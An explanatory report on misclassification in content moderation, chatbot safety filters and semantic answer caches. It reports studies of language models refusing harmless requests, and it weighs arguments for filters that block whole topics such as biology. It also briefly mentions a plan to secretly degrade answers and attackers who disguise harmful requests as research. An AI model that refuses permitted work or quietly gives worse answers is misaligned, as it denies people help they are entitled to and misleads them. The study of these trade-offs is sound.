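### Quoting an offensive claim to reject it

The rule itself caused the problem for the resident with the bad road. Moderation systems can also fail when the rule makes the right distinction but the classifier misses it. A common example is counterspeech, in which someone repeats a hateful or false claim to oppose it. TikTok's harassment rules, for instance, explicitly exempt counterspeech that is not itself harassing.

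Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A person who writes that vaccines are "an experimental gene therapy" uses the phrase, while a person who replies that it is wrong to call vaccines "an experimental gene therapy" only mentions it. The two sentences share most of their distinctive words, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary will tend to score them alike.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested how often this happens. They used existing collections of hateful or false statements, each paired with a reply that challenged it. Experts wrote the replies to hate, and social media users and recruited volunteers wrote the replies to misinformation. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

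The researchers asked several systems whether each text was hateful. An ideal system would flag every original statement and none of the replies.

| System | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate speech model | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

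The first three rows are specialised classifiers, and the last two are general language models given a written definition of each category. The margins of error are mostly between 5 and 10 points, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. On misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10% of replies and missed 8% of false statements. A classifier trained to detect fake news flagged 98% of the replies, so it had apparently learned to recognise little more than the topic.

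In a separate test, the language models had to say whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 wrongly classified 20% of the replies to hate as uses, about twice the share it flagged as hateful. It could therefore correctly leave a reply unflagged even when it mistook the reply for a use. But the two errors were related. Across both topics, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it mistook for uses and 5% of those it recognised as mentions. This gap may be partly because confusing replies are hard to classify in both tests. Gligorić and colleagues also report that prompts explaining the distinction reduced the errors, which is better evidence that the distinction matters.

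These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how often current models make the same mistake. Hidden stratification is still a risk, because counterspeech is rarer than the speech it opposes. If counterspeech makes up 5% of acceptable posts, and a system wrongly flags 20% of it but only 2% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is just 2.9%.

Under a label scheme that permits counterspeech, each wrongly flagged reply is an ordinary mistake, and relabelling more examples or writing a clearer prompt can help. Consistently wrong labels cause a different problem. For example, annotators may mistake a phrase that is friendly in one community's dialect for an insult and label it as abuse. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will then penalise ordinary conversation in that dialect.

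### Language models and disputed terms

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) reports that platforms now routinely use large language models for moderation. A platform can give a model a written policy and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. This could make a rule like the one on "shaheed" much easier to change, because the platform can edit the policy instead of relabelling thousands of old posts.

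But someone still has to decide what the words in the policy mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite two studies, by Melis and colleagues and by Fasching and colleagues, which found that models differ in their implicit definitions of "hate speech". A platform that replaces one model with another might therefore change what counts as hate speech without editing its policy.

The paper calls the broader problem ambiguity collapse, which occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out or contest the meaning. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even after a policy specifies emotional harm, people can disagree about whether an insult is bad enough to count. The concept covers both kinds of uncertainty.

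They exclude cases in which a word has several senses but only one is correct in context. If a system reads the surname in "Mr Shaheed called about the invoice" as an honorific for the dead, it has made a mistake that more context or a better model should fix. But two people who know the language, the speaker and the occasion may still disagree about whether a mourner glorifies a dead militant by using the customary honorific at his funeral, so greater accuracy will not settle the question.

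Human moderators also choose between interpretations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models differ because one model may apply its choice to a huge number of cases, people tend to accept its polished answer as final, and it usually lacks the procedures that let people trace and appeal an institution's decision.

Several of the risks they describe apply to moderation. If a model has to answer "hateful" or "not hateful", a borderline post gets the same label as a clear one, and nobody learns that it was borderline. The platform may also mistake the model's value judgement for a neutral application of its policy. If researchers or developers then train on the model's labels, its interpretation can become the standard for later systems, much as reviewers' decisions about "shaheed" probably did.

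The paper describes its contribution as conceptual. It identifies a pattern and explains why it could do harm, but does not measure how often the pattern occurs or how much harm it does. Some of its evidence comes from a study by He and colleagues, who asked a panel of models to apply the principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its chatbots. The models disagreed in 85% of the scenarios when applying a principle about what benefits humanity.

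He and colleagues treat such disagreement as inconsistency, to be reduced by clearer rules or by restricting how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it reflects reasonable differences over values, and they would still be concerned if every model agreed, since agreement could hide that anyone had made a choice. The 85% figure is compatible with both views, because models may disagree when a principle is open to interpretation or when some of them are unreliable. One way to find out would be to give informed people the same scenarios and see whether they disagree on the same ones.

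One could reply that moderation has to settle on some interpretation, because a post is either visible or it isn't, and users need to know what the rules mean to follow them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues largely accept this. They note that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, and they object only when the choice leads to one of the harms they describe.

Platforms have some options between leaving a post alone and removing it. After another recommendation from the Oversight Board, Meta began allowing some posts that depict sexual harassment without nudity, behind a warning screen, if the user is raising awareness of it. The Board reports that more than 15,000 posts met the new criteria in three months, including some that Meta would previously have removed. The Board had recommended the exception only for cases passed up to Meta's specialist teams, so applying it takes staff time.

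Another approach is to use a model's uncertainty to find unclear rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal in which a model judges each post several times, using differently worded versions of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy, who can decide what they meant and revise the text. People would then need to judge only the disputed posts.

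It would not have caught the problem with "shaheed". Meta's rule was clear, so a model that followed it would have removed the complaint about the road under every wording. Users, civil society groups and eventually Meta's own staff understood the rule and objected because they thought it was wrong.

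## Chatbot safety filters: harmless and harmful requests on the same topic

Meta's rule on "shaheed" led it to remove posts because of one word, and chatbot developers can make the same kind of rule about a whole subject. A chatbot that blocks questions about viruses would refuse both a student revising for an exam and someone who wants to spread a disease. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests, such as the student's, over-refusal.

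### Refusal training and separate filters

Developers mainly use two methods to stop harmful answers. In refusal training, they train the chatbot on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it refuses similar requests on its own. A safety classifier is a separate program that screens the conversation and blocks or redirects it when a score passes a threshold, regardless of how the chatbot would have answered.

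Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its chatbot model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage filter for cybersecurity. A probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the chatbot computes internally, screens all traffic. Most conversations need only this quick check, but any that seem related to cybersecurity go to a second language model. The system then combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.

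A model and its separate safety classifiers make different mistakes, so testing one reveals little about the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 reports that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. In the same week, the classifiers were blocking basic biology questions.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

XSTest, a set of test questions that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in Python. XSTest pairs harmless questions like this with similar harmful ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything that contains the word "kill". Refusing the Python question is an ordinary mistake, since nobody intended to forbid it.

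Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 publicly downloadable models on XSTest and three other collections of prompts. Two language models judged the answers. The table gives some of the results on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, with harmful prompts for comparison.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
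|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Airavata refused more harmless prompts than any other model, yet it gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Developers still trade one kind of error for the other when they set a threshold, but models differ so much in how well they distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones that the number of refusals is a poor guide to safety.

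The right-hand column is less certain than the left because the two judges agreed closely on refusals but much less on which answers were harmful. Many of the models are small or several years old, so the figures don't describe the leading chatbots of 2026.

Refusal rates for harmless prompts vary by topic. On a collection of prompts about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Hasan and Biswas quote a message from someone who says they are proud of their Jewish heritage, which Llama-3-8B refused to answer because its response might seem discriminatory.

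Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended the XSTest approach to 340 harmless prompts of 12 types and had people judge the answers. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the prompts, Llama-3.3 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. DeepSeek-Coder did worst on questions about fictional characters' private details, such as Harry Potter's social security number, and fully refused 64% of them.

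In this smaller comparison, the more cautious models did seem somewhat safer. Qwen2-VL refused about 91% of the harmful prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 refused only 81%. But four models are too few to outweigh the results for the 21 in the larger audit.

The researchers also wrote 30 scenarios, such as a debate for an ethics course, with 20 prompts each. Every prompt was harmless within its scenario, though many would be harmful outside it. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of the prompts on average, and DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, fully answered only a little over 60%. These refusals are harder to call mistakes, because a model cannot check whether the user is really taking an ethics course.

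### Why a model reacts to the word "kill"

The way developers write refusals for training may be part of the cause. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided refusals into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained copies of the same model on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the responses to the harmful requests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are collections of harmful requests.

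| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of harmless questions the model answered. Just moving the phrase from the beginning of the response to the end raised the share from 39% to 60%. But in some tests the model also became slightly more likely to answer harmful requests.

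A stock phrase works like a merged label. In the training data, the reply to every harmful request opens with the same words, whether the request is about counterfeiting or murder, and the model can learn to produce them whenever a request contains a word like "shoot". Kim and Kim argue that this encourages reliance on superficial cues, as the X-ray network relied on chest drains. An explanation that names the act gives the model a different target for each kind of harm, and to produce it the model has to take account of what the user wants to do.

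### Claude Fable 5 and the biology filter

Better training doesn't help if a filter's rules block harmless requests, as Meta's rule on "shaheed" blocked harmless posts. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter whose rules blocked harmless requests.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

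Another filter covered the development of advanced AI models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic at first planned to make Fable's answers on this topic worse without telling the user. After an outcry, it switched to visible fallbacks the next day. Visible fallbacks matter for accuracy as well as trust, because users can't report a mistaken block they never notice.

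That article reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a fallback. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Medical questions and defensive security work also set off the filters, and Anthropic later gave both, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, as examples of harmless content it wanted to flag less often. *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

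Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions where the fallback was correct, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also averages over users with very different interests. If 3% of all sessions concern biology and the filter blocks every one, the overall rate is only 3%, but a biology teacher would have nearly all of their sessions blocked.

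Anthropic made the category wide deliberately. Its earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure that this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable's class, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus is a common carrier for gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore had Fable fall back for most requests related to biology and chemistry until the company had a more precise filter.

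Under that rule the classifier was right to flag "What is protein?", because the question is about biology.

### Rare harm and wide categories

Mistaken blocks would be common even if the category were exactly right, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones would make 99 correct flags and 9,999 mistaken ones. About 99 of every 100 flags would be mistaken, although the classifier classifies 99% of all sessions correctly.

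If 100,000 of the sessions were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier would flag 99,000 sessions correctly and 9,000 by mistake, so 92% of its flags would be correct. The number of mistaken flags would hardly change. Mistaken flags outnumber correct ones when harmful sessions are rare, but that rarity doesn't determine which users are flagged by mistake.

A category that is too wide causes a different problem, because even a filter that makes no errors will block harmless sessions. Suppose 30,000 of the million sessions concern biology, including all 100 harmful ones. A filter that blocks every biology session and no others stops 29,900 harmless sessions. In the last row of the table, the developer narrows the category to professional research, which accounts for 4,500 sessions.

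| Filter | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at harmful sessions, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Aims at harmful sessions, wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| Blocks all biology, with no errors | 100 | 29,900 | 0.3% |
| Blocks professional biology, with no errors | 100 | 4,400 | 2.2% |

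A more accurate classifier improves the first filter, but for half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions. The third filter improves only if the developer changes the category.

A filter can have both a classifier that makes mistakes and rules that are too broad. To separate the two problems, a developer could ask people to apply the written rules to a sample of the harmless sessions that the filter flagged. If the rules allow a session, the classifier made a mistake. The other sessions were flagged because of the rules, which the developer may have made too broad by accident or on purpose.

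### The case for blocking too much

In the example, blocking all biology stops 299 harmless sessions for every harmful one. This is worthwhile if letting a harmful session through is more than 299 times as bad as a needless fallback. Suppose a harmful session has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. Each harmful session then causes an expected 0.1 deaths, and most people would accept 299 weaker biology answers to prevent that.

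Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes this argument without the numbers. It reports the company's own assessment that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In the somewhat more guarded system card for Fable 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel weapons.

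Mistakenly flagging a harmless request also hurts the user less when the system falls back to another model than when it refuses. A user who asks about protein still gets an answer from a capable model, and loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to getting the weaker model in 5% of sessions was getting it in all of them.

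That argument is convincing for a programmer who rarely asks about biology, but a biologist gained almost nothing from the early release because the filter sent most of her questions to the model she already had. Needless blocks are also worse than an annoyance if they slow down medical work, and Anthropic itself considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good.

A good reason to block a category as a whole may not justify blocking every part of it. In the example, 25,500 of the biology sessions lie outside professional research, and none of them is harmful. Blocking them causes 25,500 needless fallbacks and prevents no harm. If one of them were harmful, blocking them all would make sense only if a miss were more than about 25,000 times as bad as a fallback. That could be true if a miss might lead to a pandemic, but a developer would want some evidence that the harmful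 session exists.

### What the narrower filter changed

On 7 August 2026, after several weeks of work, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about what to allow and restrict, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Much of the improvement therefore came from defining the category more carefully.

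Anthropic reported that about 85% fewer biology requests fell back from Fable to a weaker model in its testing. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

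The announcement describes the 85% as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. If the mix of requests stayed the same and the new filter misses nothing important, at least 85% of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. In September, Anthropic described the same figure as a reduction in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This narrower claim is much weaker evidence about the filter as a whole.

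Neither announcement gives the share of harmful biology requests that the new filter misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean 90% or 99.9%. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the filter became better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones or just more lenient. In the example with 100 harmful sessions, a fall in sensitivity from 99% to 90% would let nine more through and hardly change the number of fallbacks.

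On cybersecurity, the launch announcement reports that an outside tester found no harmful single-message request that Fable 5 would carry out. Anthropic later found that Fable 5.1's filters fired consistently in every test of cyber capability, which left the model performing almost the same as Opus 4.8. These tests show that the filters catch clear examples of what they are meant to restrict, but not how the narrower biology filter handles requests near its new boundary.

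Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a similar change to the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. It also described the 60% as a drop in false positives, but said that part of the drop came from newly allowing searches for weaknesses in software. Blocking those searches was correct under the old rules, so the figure reflects both fewer mistakes and a change in what counts as a mistake.

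Anthropic still blocks some harmless requests intentionally. It gave Fable 5.1's cyber filter a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, so the filter blocks some harmless or borderline requests in case they are worse than they look. The system card doesn't count these as false positives, because it uses that term only for uses the classifier is not intended to block. The August announcement on biology does count requests inside the margin as false positives, so any comparison of the two filters' figures has to account for the different definitions.

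### Dual-use requests

Narrowing the category still leaves the 4,400 researchers and 100 attackers in the last row of the table, who all ask professional questions about biology. Such questions are dual-use, meaning they can serve good or bad ends. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse.

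If a researcher and an attacker send exactly the same words, any classifier that uses only those words must give both requests the same score. At best, it could learn that 2.2% of such requests are harmful, but not which ones. The Python question is different because a careful reader can tell from the text that nobody will get hurt.

Attackers also have a reason to make harmful requests look like harmless ones. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A classifier trained on today's harmful requests may therefore be less able to detect later ones.

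A single question may be ambiguous when a long series of questions is not, so examining more text sometimes helps. Anthropic began to keep the traffic of Fable 5's business customers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This provides more evidence but reduces privacy somewhat. If a request is still ambiguous, a developer can look for a reply that is acceptable whoever is asking, or find out more about the person.

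### Safe-completions: judging the reply

OpenAI changed how its model replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* starts with a question about the energy needed to light a firework display, which might come from a display organiser or from someone building explosives. A model with ordinary refusal training either answers in full or refuses, based on its estimate of the user's intent.

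Safe-completion training scores the model's reply instead of classifying the request. The reward has two parts:

- If a reply breaks OpenAI's safety policy, the model receives a penalty, which is larger for more serious violations.
- If a reply is safe, the model receives a reward for how helpful it is. A refusal can earn some of this reward if it explains the problem and offers safe alternatives.

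OpenAI compares two answers to a detailed technical question about fireworks. Its earlier model, o3, treated the request as harmless and answered it in full. GPT-5, which was trained with safe-completions, declined to give specifications but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. GPT-5's answer would be less useful to a real display organiser, so safe-completions don't always reduce over-refusal.

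The method adds a middle option, which can reduce the damage from merging the two groups even when they remain impossible to tell apart. In this invented example, 1% of the people who send a request are malicious.

| Reply | Loss, honest user (99%) | Loss, malicious user (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer to everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Refusal to everyone | 5 | 0 | 4.95 |
| Partial answer to everyone | 2 | 50 | 2.48 |
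| Full answer to honest users, refusal to malicious ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving everyone the partial answer halves the loss from refusing everyone, because it keeps most of the value for honest users and lets malicious users do only a twentieth of the harm they could do with a full answer. If it let them do more than about 30% of that harm, refusing everyone would be better. Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model is another middle option, since it also gives everyone part of the help.

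OpenAI reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, and that its unsafe answers were less severe. The improvement was largest on dual-use questions. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, but OpenAI says that controlled experiments on the training method gave similar results.

The two models' helpfulness scores may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI averaged them over safe replies only, and the models gave safe replies to different sets of requests. One average may therefore include harder requests than the other. OpenAI also developed the method it was evaluating.

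Judging the reply still requires a rule about which replies are safe. An engineer and an attacker may need the same technical specification, and a policy that forbids it treats them the same way, just as a topic filter does. But judging the reply usually allows a narrower restriction, because the model can leave out a few details instead of refusing the whole request.

### Verified access: adding information about the user

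A verified-access programme supplies the missing information about who is making a request. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters in certain fields and is open only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the United States government, lets approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 for professional research while all the other filters stay on. Its Cyber Verification Program gave people who defend computer systems looser filters on some less capable models, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models. Fable 5.1 still redirects several kinds of security work that these users need, including authorised attempts to break into a client's systems.

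Verifying users changes the odds that a request is harmful, even when the wording is the same. In the earlier example of 4,500 professional biology sessions, suppose that vetting admits the people behind 90% of the honest sessions and 1 of the 100 harmful ones.

| Group | Honest sessions | Harmful sessions | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 4,400 | 100 | 2.2% |
| Verified users | 3,960 | 1 | 0.03% |
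| Unverified users | 440 | 99 | 18% |

A developer could now answer verified users in full and block the rest. Needless blocks would fall from 4,400 to 440, but one harmful session would be allowed. A classifier that read only the requests could not do this if the wording were the same in all three rows.

The benefit of verified access depends entirely on how well users are vetted. An employee of a respectable laboratory can have bad intentions, and even one harmful session may be unacceptable if it could lead to a catastrophe. Verified access therefore works better with some filtering still in place, as in the life-sciences programme.

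Vetting also separates people who can prove a professional need from people who can't. Anyone who asks can get a safe-completion, but an enrolled scientist gets the full answer. In September 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to some organisations in the United States, though it was working with the government to include more there and abroad. A virologist at a foreign university who asked the same question as an enrolled American scientist would still get her answer from the weaker model.

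## Answer caches: similar questions given the same stored reply

A semantic cache groups similar questions so that a chatbot can run its language model less often. It stores past questions with their answers, and when a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the service returns the stored answer. This treats the two questions as if they had the same meaning. If one person asks how to enable two-factor login and the next asks how to disable it, the second may get instructions for enabling it.

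Caching is attractive because many questions recur. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) cites studies suggesting that about a third of web searches and chatbot requests repeat or resemble earlier ones. An ordinary cache would miss the reworded requests because it requires identical text.

### From a question to a stored answer

A typical cache turns the new question into an embedding, finds the stored question with the nearest embedding and computes how similar the two are. If the similarity passes a threshold, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one, which the cache usually stores.

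The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. Embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and embeddings at right angles have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example in which every embedding has a length of 7.

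| Question | Embedding | Similarity to the stored question |
|---|---|---|
| Stored: "How do I enable two-factor login?" | (6, 3, 2) | 49/49 = 1 |
| "How do I disable two-factor login?" | (6, 2, 3) | 48/49 = 0.98 |
| "Can you text me a code whenever I sign in?" | (3, 6, 2) | 40/49 = 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the second person gets the wrong instructions and the third causes a needless call to the model. A threshold of 0.8 avoids the needless call, but the second person still gets the wrong instructions. A threshold of 0.99 prevents the error, but the cache reuses nothing. No threshold handles both questions correctly, because the opposite question is closer to the stored one than the paraphrase is.

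Questions with identical text can need different answers. "Is the museum open today?" has a similarity of 1 with itself, but Monday's answer may be wrong on Tuesday. The answer to "How much is the second one?" depends on the earlier conversation. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) describes the recipe for Amazon's ElastiCache, which handles conversations by embedding the most recent messages together and then applying a single cosine threshold.

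### Opposite meanings with similar embeddings

Real embedding models can produce the same pattern as the invented example. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the model gte-base-en-v1.5 gave a sentence a similarity of 0.82 with its paraphrase and 0.94 with its simple negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

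These are single examples. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning on a deployed program that uses cosine similarity to check whether the meaning has stayed the same. The program raises an alarm if the similarity falls below 0.60. It raised none, because the lowest score was 0.83. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

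Raising the threshold would not have helped much, since 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Changes to a number or unit were among the hardest to detect. The AUC for separating these rewrites from faithful ones was 0.16 on one set of texts and 0.07 on another, far below chance, so a rewrite with the wrong quantity usually looked closer to the original than a faithful one. The AUC for negations was about 0.44. Published figures for names and dates are harder to find.

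Frias's explanation is that reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully often replaces most of the words. When reversals and paraphrases had the same number of words in common with the original, the two best of nine embedding setups separated them with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. So the embeddings contain some information about the reversal, but the similarity score mixes it with changes of wording.

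A rule that also counted shared words scored 0.75 on one set of texts but 0.53, close to chance, on a set from a separate writing session. Frias's test sets were small and had a single annotator, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Choosing a threshold

Operators can choose a similarity threshold by testing, but the best value depends on the embedding model. *MeanCache* (2024) found that the best threshold for the Albert model was 0.78, and 14% of the matches at that threshold were still wrong.

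Baral and colleagues tested nine embedding models on 74,265 pairs of sentences and found that models that did well on the usual test did not do as well in a cache. The usual test checks whether true pairs score higher than false ones. A cache compares each question with everything it has stored and acts on the nearest match, so a large cache has many chances to contain a misleading match.

The best model scored 0.833 on the usual test. On a measure that averages the share of correct matches across all levels of cache use, it scored 0.445 out of a possible 0.809. This measure may be too strict, because it counted only the sentence paired with the question as correct, even if another stored sentence meant the same. Most of the team worked at Redis, which sells caching software.

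### vCache: a rule for each stored question

Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, in *Verified Semantic Prompt Caching*, replace the single threshold with a separate rule for each stored question. The operator of their system, vCache, sets a maximum error rate δ, such as 1% of all questions.

vCache learns from the questions it sends to the model. After each call, it checks whether the new answer agrees with the stored answer it could have used, and records the result with the similarity score. For each stored question, it fits a curve that estimates the chance of agreement at each level of similarity. It then makes a pessimistic estimate, w, of the chance that the stored answer is wrong, which allows for how little evidence it has. The chance that it reuses the answer is

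chance of reuse = δ / w (or 1, if w is smaller than δ)

If δ is 1% and w is 5%, vCache reuses the answer 20% of the time and calls the model the other 80%. The chance that a question gets a wrong reused answer is then 20% × 5% = 1%, which is the limit δ. The model calls provide new evidence, which can lower w.

In the login example, vCache would record disagreements for the opposite question, at a similarity of 0.98, and agreements for the paraphrase, at 0.82. Because its curve rises with similarity, it cannot reuse the stored reply for the paraphrase without also reusing it for the opposite question. It would instead call the model more often at both scores. This limits the harm from treating the two questions alike, but vCache doesn't learn to tell them apart.

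### What the guarantee covers

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) explain in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that the limit holds if the curves have the right shape and the questions are drawn independently from an unchanging mix. They compared their own system, Surplus, with vCache and fixed thresholds in 15 tests, using five streams of questions and three error limits. The table gives the share of questions answered from the cache on three of the streams at the 1% limit.

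| Cache | Chat prompts | Classification prompts | Web searches | Tests within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 0.97 | 65.6% (over limit) | 15.9% | 23.2% (over limit) | 9 of 15 |
| Fixed threshold, 0.99 | 32.3% (over limit) | 14.8% | 8.6% (over limit) | 10 of 15 |
| vCache | 16.4% | 17.4% | 3.5% | 14 of 15 |
| Surplus | 25.5% | 25.5% | 6.9% | 15 of 15 |

In its worst run, the cache with the 0.97 threshold gave wrong answers to about 5.2% of all questions. vCache exceeded its error limit only on a stream sorted by subject, where the mix of questions kept changing and the error rate reached about 2.9% against a limit of 2%.

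On the three streams in the table, vCache's error rate was only 12–55% of the allowed limit. It needs at least four recorded comparisons for a stored question before it reuses the answer, and many questions never get that many. Surplus pools the evidence from paraphrases of the same question. It also audits the cache by sending the model a random share of the questions it could answer from the cache. If it audits 5% and finds three wrong stored answers, it has probably served about 57 other wrong answers (3 × 95/5), and it becomes stricter if the estimated total is higher than the limit allows so far.

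The limit applies to all questions, including those the model answers from scratch, so it can allow a high error rate among reused answers. If 3.5% of searches get a stored answer and the limit allows wrong stored answers for 1% of all searches, up to 29% of the stored answers could be wrong. Since vCache's error rate was at most 55% of its limit, no more than about 16% of its stored answers were wrong.

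"Wrong" here normally means that the stored answer disagrees with the one the model would give now. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache built on vCache's method with a model that was right only 8–38% of the time. Checked against the correct answers, 62–92% of the reused answers were wrong, because the cache had repeated the model's mistakes.

The results also depend on how strictly the judge defines agreement. When Cui and colleagues used a stricter language model as the judge, vCache and Surplus reused only 44–62% as many answers as before. On web searches, human reviewers were stricter than the labels used in the main test, so that test's error rates are probably too low by human standards.

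### Checking the meaning directly

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that asking a language model whether two questions mean the same before returning a stored answer adds a model call to many requests and removes much of the time saved. Its system, Krites, checks borderline matches after the user has received a reply and approves good ones for next time. A mistaken approval can affect every later user who asks the same thing. If 10% of traffic uses approved matches and the checker wrongly approves 3% of the pairs it judges, the extra error is at most 0.3% of all questions.

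Another option is to improve how questions are compared. *MVR-cache* (2026) divides each question into segments and gives each its own embedding, so a small difference between questions is less likely to be missed. The paper reports more reuse than vCache within the same error limits, but the segmenting model needs training, which the researchers did separately for each dataset in their main tests. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, reuse on web searches rose only from 3.01% of questions to 3.17%.

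### Evidence from working services

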